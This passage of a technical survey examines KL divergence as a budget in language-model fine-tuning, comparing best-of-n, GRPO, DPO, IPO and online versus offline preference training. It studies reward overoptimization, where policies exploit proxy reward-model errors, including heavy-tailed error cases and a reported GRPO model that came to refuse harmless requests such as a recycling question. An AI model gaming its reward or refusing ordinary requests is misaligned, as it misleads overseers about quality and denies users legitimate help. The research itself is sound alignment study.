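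A logarithmic reward penalises bad responses more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises ln v by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. The reward also depends only on rank, so a huge score from a faulty reward model counts no more than any other top score. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the method harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning.

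*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to minimize the KL divergence between the trained model and the best-of-n distribution. The method, vBoN, estimates each response's percentile by comparing its score with the scores of responses sampled from the base policy.

#### How close the trained models came

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews using vBoN, ordinary PPO, DPO and BoNBoN, the imitation method of Gui and colleagues. They varied the strength of each method and made separate plots of win rate and mean reward against KL. On each plot, vBoN produced half of the models that no other trained model beat on both axes. DPO produced 42 percent of these models on one plot, and PPO produced 33 percent on the other.

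Best-of-n still did better than any trained model, which is evidence that training loses some performance even when it aims at exactly the best-of-n distribution. The percentages don't measure how much is lost, because they are based on counts of models on the frontier, not on the gap in nats between two curves. They also depend on how many settings a study tries for each method.

With BoNBoN, which uses no policy gradient, Gui and colleagues drew up to eight responses to each prompt from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained it on the best and worst of them. One part of the loss raises the probability of the best response. The other sets the difference between the log density ratios of the best and worst responses to its value under best-of-n, which is (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). For n = 8 this is 18 nats, although the KL of best-of-8 is only 1.2 nats. The difference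 is much larger than the KL because best-of-n almost never returns the worst responses, and KL gives little weight to responses that the optimized policy rarely writes.

Gui and colleagues report that BoNBoN came closer to best-of-n than DPO, IPO or simply training on the best responses, but they show the trained models' KLs only on a plot. Training on the best responses barely improved on the base policy, and Amini and colleagues also found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL. Even with a correct target, the result therefore depends on how well the model can learn that target from a limited number of examples.

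Sessa and colleagues measured how far their models were from the best-of-n distribution. They fine-tuned a T5 language model to summarize news articles, with n = 8, and estimated the KL in both directions every 500 steps. Combining the two directions in the training loss brought both down, and it raised the average log percentile much more than training on best-of-8 samples alone did. These measurements are enough to recover the KL from the base policy, because

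KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ best-of-n) + ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln v)

where the average is over the trained model's responses. For a perfect imitator of best-of-8, the first term is zero and the average is −1/8, which gives the expected 1.20 nats. A model that is 2 nats from best-of-8, with an average ln v of −0.2, would be 2.7 nats from the base policy. It would have slightly worse scores than best-of-8 and more than twice the KL.

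#### Repeated imitation

Imitating best-of-n for a large n is difficult because small errors in the percentiles become large errors in the target. Sessa and colleagues therefore imitate a small n, such as 2, and periodically replace the model that supplies the comparison samples with the latest trained model. Applying best-of-2 ten times is the same as applying best-of-1,024 once. In the ideal case, each round after the first few adds about 0.69 nats of KL, for a total of 5.9 after ten rounds. KL would grow linearly with the number of rounds, whereas it grows quadratically in PPO.

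A real model copies each round imperfectly. Any unnecessary change becomes part of the next round's starting point, so nothing in the later rounds pulls the model back towards the original base policy. Despite this, Sessa and colleagues report a better trade-off between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning achieves for Google's Gemma models.

### KL in reasoning and agent training

Since 2025, much reinforcement learning has used rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the above-average answers more probable.

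According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while the usual GRPO implementation adds it directly to the training loss. By that point GRPO has already rescaled the rewards, so its KL coefficient weighs nats against standard deviations of reward within a group. A coefficient of 0.01 in GRPO is therefore not comparable to 0.01 in ordinary PPO.

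*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of alternatives to GRPO, includes a theorem about the standard algorithm. With very large groups and no clipping (the cap on how much one update can change a response's weight in the loss), each round's solution is an exponential tilt of the reference model by the rescaled reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the current model is right with probability p. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/(c · √(p(1 − p)))), where c is the penalty coefficient. This factor is at least exp(2/c), or nearly 500 million when c is 0.1. The ideal solution is therefore almost always correct, and the penalty does little to limit accuracy and mainly discourages changes unrelated to correctness.

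#### The least KL that a gain in accuracy needs

A reward with only two values also makes the minimum KL easy to calculate. To raise accuracy from p to q, a policy needs at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

nats on average. Haldar and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 21.4 to 71.7 percent, which requires at least 0.58 nats. On MATH500, a harder set, it rose from 25.7 to 60.6 percent, which requires at least 0.27.

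These are lower limits, and the true minimum is higher if the improvement comes mainly from problems the base model could hardly solve. Turning a one-in-a-thousand chance into a certainty takes 6.9 nats. A trained model could still easily use many times the minimum, because solutions are long. A drift of 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution adds up to 10 nats, about 17 times the minimum for the GSM8K result. To find out how much of a run's KL went toward making answers correct, researchers would have to measure the KL per response from the original model and compare it with this minimum.

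With a checker that compares final answers, the excess KL also means something different than it does with a learned reward model. The checker doesn't reward length or a confident tone. It also doesn't score the reasoning before the final answer, so that reasoning can drift in any direction that doesn't affect correctness.

#### Which model the penalty refers to

Recent training papers measure KL from different reference models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) measures the penalty from the frozen starting model, so it limits the total distance from that model. The paper also points out that when nearly all answers in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of the answers are wrong. On such questions, what remains is mainly the penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point.

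*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead uses a GRPO baseline with a penalty of 0.04 on the KL from the recent policy that generated the current batch. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, GRPO without this penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rose during training.

A penalty on the KL from the previous policy limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the base policy. If distance is the square root of KL, an update of 0.01 nats moves the policy a distance of 0.1. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the distance is 10 and the KL from the base policy is 100 nats. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, the KL would be about 1 nat. A paper that reports only a small KL between successive policies therefore gives almost no information about the KL from the base policy.

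The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual penalty is the "reverse KL", KL(π ‖ π₀), the same quantity as on the axis of overoptimization plots. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), on the loss of variety in this kind of training, notes that this penalty becomes very large when the trained model favours something to which the base model gives almost no probability. The penalty for abandoning good solutions is much smaller. Keeping only one of two equally common ways to solve a problem uses 0.69 nats, and keeping one of ten uses 2.3.

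#### Learned rewards in 2026

Overoptimization still occurs in newer models when the reward is learned. Haldar and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up refusing harmless requests too, including a question about how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Across their tests of safety and general ability, the GRPO models scored below DPO models of the same size. They attribute this to exploitation of the reward model. Adding preference pairs to the training data of a related method greatly reduced the problem.

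## How direct preference methods spend KL

DPO, IPO and SLiC limit how far a model moves from the base policy without computing a KL. Their coefficient β determines how far training should separate the preferred and rejected responses in the data, but the resulting KL also depends on how training changes the probabilities of all other responses. In experiments from 2024, the same β led to different KLs across loss functions and model sizes. At equal KL, training on a fixed data set gave worse results than training with the same loss on fresh samples from the model.

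### One loss with three shapes

In the DPO derivation, the difference in reward between two responses is β times the difference between their log density ratios. Let y_w be the preferred response of a pair and y_l the rejected one. The difference between their log density ratios is the margin

m = ln [π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − ln [π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)]

Putting β · m in place of the difference in reward turns any loss function for reward models into one that trains the policy directly:

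loss = average over the pairs in the data of g(β · m)

Rafailov and colleagues use this form in their 2024 study of overoptimization to treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family with different choices of g. The last two columns of the table come from minimizing each loss for a single pair.

| Method | g(z), where z = β · m | Best margin if annotators always prefer y_w | Best margin if they prefer y_w 75% of the time |
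|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | No limit | 1.10/β |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1/β | 0.50/β |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1/β or more | 1/β |

When labels are consistent and β = 0.1, IPO's target is a margin of 10 nats. To reach it, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow to about 22,000 times its value under the base policy. DPO has no target margin, and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, to 54 percent of its initial size at 1/β and 9 percent at 3/β, but never reaches zero. Beyond 1/β, SLiC's gradient is zero and IPO's reverses, reducing the margin.

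Even papers that use the same loss can have different targets at the same β. Tang and colleagues define IPO with (z − 0.5)², which halves the target margin, so their β of 0.1 sets a target of 5 nats. Their main text gives the target margin as β/2, which would make a larger β a weaker constraint, but the appendix version matches their description of β as regularization strength.

How hard DPO pulls on a pair also depends on how the base policy ranks the two responses. Suppose β is 1 and the base policy gives the preferred response a log probability 3 nats below that of the rejected one. After training narrows the gap to 1 nat, the margin is 2 and the pull has fallen to about a quarter of its initial strength, although the model is still more likely to write the rejected response. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this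 "premature satisfaction". They found that the reference model ranked about 45 percent of the pairs in a public data set the wrong way round, even when that model had already been through preference training. Ignoring the reference model's ranking on such pairs improved scores on instruction-following benchmarks by an average of 41 percent relative to DPO.

However, DPO's weaker pull is not obviously a mistake for a given KL budget. If the base policy strongly favoured the worse of two responses and the tilt is mild, an exponentially tilted policy also leaves the better response less likely. Pulling harder on such pairs probably increases KL, so higher benchmark scores alone don't show that a method uses KL more efficiently.

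### Nominal and realized budgets

β sets a nominal budget. The realized budget is the KL that the trained model turns out to have, and the loss does not determine it because only the responses in the data appear in the loss.

Suppose the data for the toy bridge question contain a single comparison, in which annotators preferred the correct year to "I am not sure." All four policies in the table, including the tilted one, have the same margin on this pair, 2.40 nats, so they have the same DPO, IPO or SLiC loss at any β.

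| | Tilted policy | Policy with the least KL | Never "I do not know" | Mostly "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure." | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| "I do not know." | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The correct year (mean proxy reward) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| KL from the base policy, in nats | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

A policy with this margin can have any KL from 0.42 to about 1.2 nats. The last policy in the table has a loss as low as the tilted policy's, yet it gives the correct year 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the base policy.

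Rafailov and colleagues describe direct preference training as a regression with far more unknowns than observations, so many policies can reach the same minimum loss, and some of them put a lot of probability on responses outside the data. More comparisons would narrow the range of these policies, but a real data set covers a tiny share of the responses a language model can write. The simplest case they give has three responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. If the base policy gives those two responses equal probability, a policy that splits all its probability evenly between them minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which no annotator has seen.

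This freedom disappears if the policy can only be an exact tilt of the base policy by some reward function. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that minimizing the DPO loss over such policies is the same problem as fitting the reward function. A neural network trained on the DPO loss isn't restricted this way, so how it generalizes from the pairs determines which of the many solutions it reaches, and therefore how much KL it uses.

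#### Why fresh samples supply a KL penalty

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the direct preference loss acts like a KL penalty near the base policy. Expanding the loss around a margin m of zero gives a linear term, which favours separating the two responses, and a squared term, which resists it. If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀).

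The average of m² over independent pairs is twice the variance of the log density ratio among the sampled responses, so the squared term penalizes changing the log probabilities of those responses by different amounts. With samples from the current policy, a response that gains a lot of probability soon appears in the samples and adds to the variance. With a fixed data set, training can lower the log ratios of all the responses in the data by the same amount without increasing the penalty, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data set.

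Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a problem with four possible responses, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. When β was large, the gradient of the squared term on fixed data pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient. As β decreased, the agreement dropped quickly, and in some cases the gradients pointed in opposing directions. The implicit penalty therefore fails at low β, where the policy moves furthest and a limit is most necessary.

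Rafailov and colleagues tracked how probability moved in a small network that chose one of three actions at each of several steps. They first trained it to imitate three sequences of actions, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC with a single preference between two of them. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss had many equally good solutions. A single preference is extremely little data, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how large the effect would be in a language model.

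### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In their language-model experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used each of the three losses with seven values of β. Every model had supervised training on the summarization data and then one pass (an epoch) through about 92,000 preference pairs. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the data set. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little.

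With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, although there was no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. A smaller test of DPO and SLiC, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and Anthropic's dialogue data, gave similar curves.

Runs with wide KL budgets reached their best win rate after about a quarter of the epoch, and their win rate then fell as the KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, soon after the 150-update learning rate warmup ended. Each run had only a few checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

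#### The same β, different KLs

A smaller β gave a higher KL for every loss, but at the same β, IPO ended at lower KLs than DPO and SLiC and overoptimized less. Rafailov and colleagues connect this to IPO's fixed target margin, which DPO lacks. Part of the difference may arise because the margin that minimizes IPO's loss is less than half of DPO's when a quarter of the labels disagree.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KLs than the larger models. They also began to overoptimize almost immediately and had much lower win rates. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. But in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. That experiment used a separate proxy reward model of fixed size, which determined the errors the policy could exploit. In direct preference training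 the policy is also the reward model, so a smaller policy also has larger errors in its implied reward.

#### A fit that does not identify the method

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their curves with the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, using the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold reward. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but about the same error as a quadratic in d, the square root of KL. The formula for best-of-n is a quadratic in d, so the data cannot show whether direct methods overoptimize more like reinforcement learning or more like best-of-n.

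The two formulas differ mainly well past the peak. Win rates are also a poor substitute for gold reward at the extremes. They are bounded between zero and one, and the base policy already wins some comparisons, whereas both formulas equal zero at d = 0.

#### KL spent on length

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of each model's own responses predicted their log density ratios, which gives some indication of what the model spent its KL on. Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter models than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates preferred from rejected responses.

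Adding a length correction to the DPO loss changed how win rate varied with KL, but win rate still declined at high KL. In part of the range, the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO. Length is therefore only one of several features that DPO training exploits.

Neither the loss nor the model's accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. Larger models ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, but among models of the same size, ranking accuracy had no clear relationship to summary quality. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. Developers who watch only the training loss would not know that the model had passed its peak.

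### The same loss on fresh and fixed data

Tang and colleagues compared offline and online training with the same loss function, IPO. Offline training uses preference pairs from a fixed data set. Online training samples two responses from the current policy at each step, and a separate preference model labels the better one.

The experiments used T5 language models and four public data sets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare pairs of answers. A preference model with 11 billion parameters provided the gold judgements and relabelled every data set. The offline runs trained on these labels directly. The online runs first used the same labels to train a proxy preference model with 770 million parameters, the same size as the policy, so both approaches started from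 the same information.

Quality was measured as the win rate against a fixed policy on 2,048 prompts, with the gold model as judge. The fixed policy had been trained online against the same gold model. KL was estimated from one response to each of 256 prompts by summing the exact next-token KL at each position.

On all four data sets, the win rates of both online and offline training rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally had a higher win rate at equal KL and a higher peak. The difference between the peaks was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

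#### Which way the hyperparameter sweep leans

The online results come from a single setting, with a β of 0.1, one learning rate and 4,000 training steps. For offline training, Tang and colleagues pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths to find its best result at each KL. Comparing the best online and offline results at each KL therefore favors offline training, which had many more attempts, so the true gap may be larger than the plots suggest.

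Two details weaken this argument. The online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summarization, so it was a good choice for that task but untested on others. Comparing typical points instead of the best ones would also count badly chosen offline settings against offline training, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

#### Five explanations for the gap

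Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap exists because online training sees more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline data set. Offline training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the updates were identical. Randomly shuffling the same pairs removed most of the online advantage, except on Chatbot Arena, while a small amount of shuffling did no harm. The online advantage therefore depends mostly on training with responses that resemble what the policy currently writes.

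To test whether low-quality responses in the original data were also holding offline training back, the researchers replaced the data with pairs from a policy that had completed online training and had a high win rate. Offline training on these better responses hardly improved on the starting model. This result fits the argument about nominal budgets, because the starting model rarely writes such responses, and ranking them against each other gives little information about the responses it does write.

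Their third idea was that the proxy preference model ranks responses more accurately than a policy trained offline. It did, scoring 70 to 90 percent on its training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70 percent. But accuracy didn't predict how well a policy wrote. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline ones, even though they ranked the pairs in the original data set slightly worse than chance.

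Tang and colleagues also trained policies with a simpler loss that only makes the preferred response of each pair more probable. Online training still outperformed offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the two were about equal. With this loss, however, offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training, so the variety of responses mattered more than it had with IPO.

Finally, they increased the policy from 770 million to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Larger policies reached higher peak performance at about the same KL. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on the shuffled online data shrank considerably. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close.

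Offline training consistently worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing responses from an early and a late online checkpoint did not help, even though the responses differed clearly in quality. Responses from the starting model make the data resemble the first stage of online training, when the implicit KL penalty still works.

### What the online and offline comparison holds fixed

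PPO and best-of-n differ in their objective, optimization method and KL estimate. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, both policies have the same architecture, starting weights and loss, and their KL is measured the same way. They differ mainly in the source of their training pairs, so a gap between them at equal KL is much easier to interpret.

Even at equal KL, offline training may use more of its KL than online training on changes unrelated to preference. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell during training in every setting, and fell most in offline training. That probability must have moved to other responses, and nothing in the loss directs it to better ones.

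Some of the gap could therefore come from KL used on changes that don't affect quality. Suppose that offline training uses four nats on such changes for every nat that affects quality, while online training uses none. If the two methods were otherwise identical, the offline curve would be the online curve stretched to the right, reaching each win rate at five times the KL. Offline training would do worse at low KL, reach the same peak at a higher KL, and do better at high KL because it had overoptimized less.

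Changes that use KL without affecting quality can explain part of the gap at low KL, but not why online training had higher peaks on all four data sets. Offline training must have made harmful changes or missed useful ones. The difference in peaks is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on KL, the horizontal axis, though it does depend on both searches having found their best settings. Separating neutral changes from harmful ones would require measuring how much of each policy's KL raised a preference score, which offline training doesn't itself produce.

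The models in this experiment are small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues list the absence of state-of-the-art models among their limitations.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has more often tested parts of the explanation than repeated the full comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tried to give offline training the KL penalty that online training gets from fresh samples. They multiplied each pair's loss by the product of its two responses' density ratios, so that on average the weighted data match samples from the current policy. They capped this weight because the product can become very large.

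The experiments trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters for two epochs on the Reddit summarization task. A gold reward model labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. At a β of 0.01, the performance of ordinary DPO and most of the variants designed to restrain it peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data, then declined as KL rose. The weighted version levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats (a d of about 5.5), and its performance did not decline. At a β of 0.1, it reached a higher KL than the other methods and won more often, so its advantage did not come only from staying closer to the base policy.

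The method may nevertheless work largely as a stopping rule. If training lowers the log probability of both responses in a pair by 5 nats, the weight on that pair falls to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further effect. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the density ratios shrank during training and compare the result to early stopping. Their language-model experiments include no online run, so they don't show how much of the gap to online training the weighting closes.

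*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* makes the opposite comparison to the 2024 one, using different losses with the same source of data. It compares a new algorithm with PPO, and both learn from fresh samples. The researchers varied the KL coefficient for each and plotted reward against final KL on the summarization and Anthropic dialogue tasks. The two curves differed by little more than noise. Together with the results of Tang and colleagues, this suggests that the source of the training responses affects the reward gained at a given KL more than the exact loss does. The evidence is limited because the plots used the reward model's score, not a gold reward.

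A policy trained on preferences online is still limited in what it can discover. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes this training as reshaping the responses a model already produces more than adding new ones. Online training can expose ranking errors that a fixed data set would miss, but only among responses the model writes.

Direct preference training can move a model away from its reference in ways the preference data does not supervise, as an experiment with very short outputs shows. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of loudspeaker settings in a strict format. They swept β from 0 to 1 for offline DPO and for GRPO, which learns from its own samples. DPO models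 with a low β increasingly produced malformed answers. No pair in the data penalized these errors, so nothing in the loss stopped them from becoming more probable. GRPO gave every malformed answer the lowest possible reward and kept the format intact even with no KL penalty. In a separate test of GRPO with only two samples per prompt, however, the smaller model got the format right 81 percent of the time.

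A comparison at equal β is even harder to interpret than one at equal KL. Setting β to 0 in GRPO removes the KL penalty, and training continues on the reward alone. In the DPO loss, a β of 0 multiplies every margin by zero, so the loss is constant and the model receives no training signal.

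## Equal KL, unequal risk from rare outputs

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a huge relative increase in the probability of one rare response adds little to it. Two policies at the same KL can differ greatly in how often they write something that the base policy almost never writes. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most n, while training has no such limit.

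### How far a rare response can rise

Best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of its n draws produced it. If the base policy writes the response with probability q, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is at most n · q. The density ratio of best-of-n to the base policy therefore cannot exceed n, however inaccurate the reward model is. The same limit applies to groups of responses. If the base policy reveals private data in one answer in a million, best-of-100 does so in at most one in 10,000.

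Suppose instead that a trained policy behaves like the base policy, except that it writes one particular response with probability a instead of q. Its KL is

a · ln(a/q) + (1 − a) · ln[(1 − a)/(1 − q)]

The table shows the value of a at which this equals the KL of best-of-100, 3.62 nats.

| Base probability of the response | Highest probability under best-of-100 | Probability under a trained policy with the same KL |
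|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.095 | 0.62 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001 | 0.20 |
| One in a billion billion | 10^(−16) | 0.095 |

Over a million requests, best-of-100 would return the one-in-a-billion response 0.1 times on average, while the trained policy would write it about 200,000 times. Making the response another billion times rarer under the base model only halves its probability under the trained policy. In general, if the response has probability q under the base model and a under the trained policy, a KL of K nats guarantees only that a is at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/q). A response's rarity under the base model therefore gives very weak protection.

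The trained policy in the table is possible but not typical. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses it samples, so a one-in-a-billion response must become more common before training can reinforce it, for example because training favours similar responses. Most of a real policy's KL probably comes from ordinary changes in style and content, but the KL value alone cannot rule out the dangerous case.

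### When a KL penalty fails

The risk is greatest when a reward model mistakenly gives some rare responses extremely high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, models the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and examines when a KL penalty still leads to a high gold reward. This depends partly on how heavy the tail of the error's distribution is. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

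If the base policy's proxy scores have a heavy upper tail, some policy can reach any chosen mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. These responses score more than t on average, so the mean rises by about c or more. If the base policy scores above t with probability p, the KL is roughly (c/t) · ln[c/(t · p)]. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

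Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and the policy raises this probability to 2/t for one chosen t. If t is 100, 2 percent of the policy's responses score above it, and mean reward rises by 3.0 at a KL of 0.18 nats. If t is 1,000, only 0.2 percent do, and mean reward rises by the same amount at 0.027 nats. If scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this gain would require at least 6.0 nats.

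The square-root bound on proxy reward also fails when the reward has heavy tails. The normalizing constant of an exponential tilt is then infinite, however weak the tilt, so no tilted policy exists and a KL-penalized objective has no maximum.

The policies in this proof need not improve the gold reward. If the gold reward has a light tail, its gain must go to zero as the KL does, so nearly all of the extra proxy reward is error. Applying the same construction to the negative of the gold reward shows that a policy with a tiny KL can lose an arbitrarily large amount of gold reward if the gold reward has a heavy tail of very bad responses.

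#### When it succeeds

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gold reward of the optimal KL-penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, under certain conditions. The error and the gold reward must be independent and both have light tails, and the gold reward must have no upper limit.

Even when the proxy's error is light-tailed, strict selection can fail to raise the average gold reward if the error is not independent of the gold reward. In a counterexample from the paper, the gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of gold reward, but the highest proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As selection becomes stricter, the average gold reward of the selected responses returns to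 the base policy's average.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found in 2022, because the two reward models Kwa's team tested appeared to have light tails. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter model, Starling, also looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous for random sequences.

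They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, but its log probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL of 13.35 nats but gain only about 0.02 in mean score. This result is reassuring for Starling, but tests of two reward models with one search method cannot rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

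Even with a heavy tail, training might not find the low-KL policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. They worry more about training that adjusts the penalty to hold a target KL, because a policy could then raise its proxy reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse and using the saved KL for more extreme exploits.

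Theory that treats KL as a budget still depends on the reward having light tails. For example, the proof of the 2026 bound from Aouad and colleagues requires the average of exp(t · reward) to be finite.

### Measures that give more weight to large ratios

Several alternatives to KL are more sensitive to large increases in probability. In the table, R is a response's density ratio, and all averages are over responses from the optimized policy. The best-of-n values are exact when scores never tie and each response is very unlikely, and are upper bounds otherwise. Mroueh derives the chi-squared and Rényi values with the same argument that gives the KL bound.

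| Measure | Formula | Value for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of ln R | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
| Chi-squared divergence | (average of R) − 1 | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) |
| Rényi divergence of order α | ln[average of R^(α − 1)]/(α − 1) | ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) |
| Largest density ratio | maximum of R over all responses | n |

The next table applies these measures to four policies with a KL of 3.62 nats, assuming normally distributed proxy scores.

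| Policy | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Chi-squared divergence | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw until the response is in the top 2.7 percent | 3.62 | 36 | 37 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.92 | 49 | 100 |
| Exponential tilt by score | 7.23 | 1,380 | No limit |
| One-in-a-billion response raised to 0.20 | 17.5 | 39 million | 200 million |

#### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is ε, its mean absolute error on the optimized policy's responses is at most ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This limit is 7.1ε for best-of-100 and about 6,300ε for the policy in the last row. KL and ε alone give no such limit, because the error on a rare enough response can be arbitrarily large even when both are fixed.

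Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same idea to guarantee an improvement in gold reward. They assume that the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r over the base policy's behaviour. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

gain in gold reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

For best-of-n with normal proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations, at n = 5, and disappears beyond n = 21. The bound is conservative because it holds even for the worst possible errors. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the gold gain would be 0.93 at n = 5 and would keep rising with n.

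The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the proxy reward came from a small reward model and the gold reward from a larger one. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so it is only weak evidence for chi-squared over KL in this setting. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

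In the other four environments, which distributions the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could choose nearly the same doses as the base policy at each step and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the distributions of situations and actions that the two policies produce. For single chatbot replies this is the same as comparing responses, but the difference could matter for agents that use tools over many steps.

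Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, compare the density ratios allowed by a KL penalty alone and by a KL penalty combined with a chi-squared penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the penalty coefficient is β, the optimal KL-penalized policy can have a density ratio as high as exp(R_max/β). Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to a constant times 1 + R_max/β. With R_max/β = 20, the first limit is about 485 million and the second is 21 times the constant. They turn the combined penalty into a preference-training method by replacing ln R with R + ln R in the DPO loss, where R is the density ratio.

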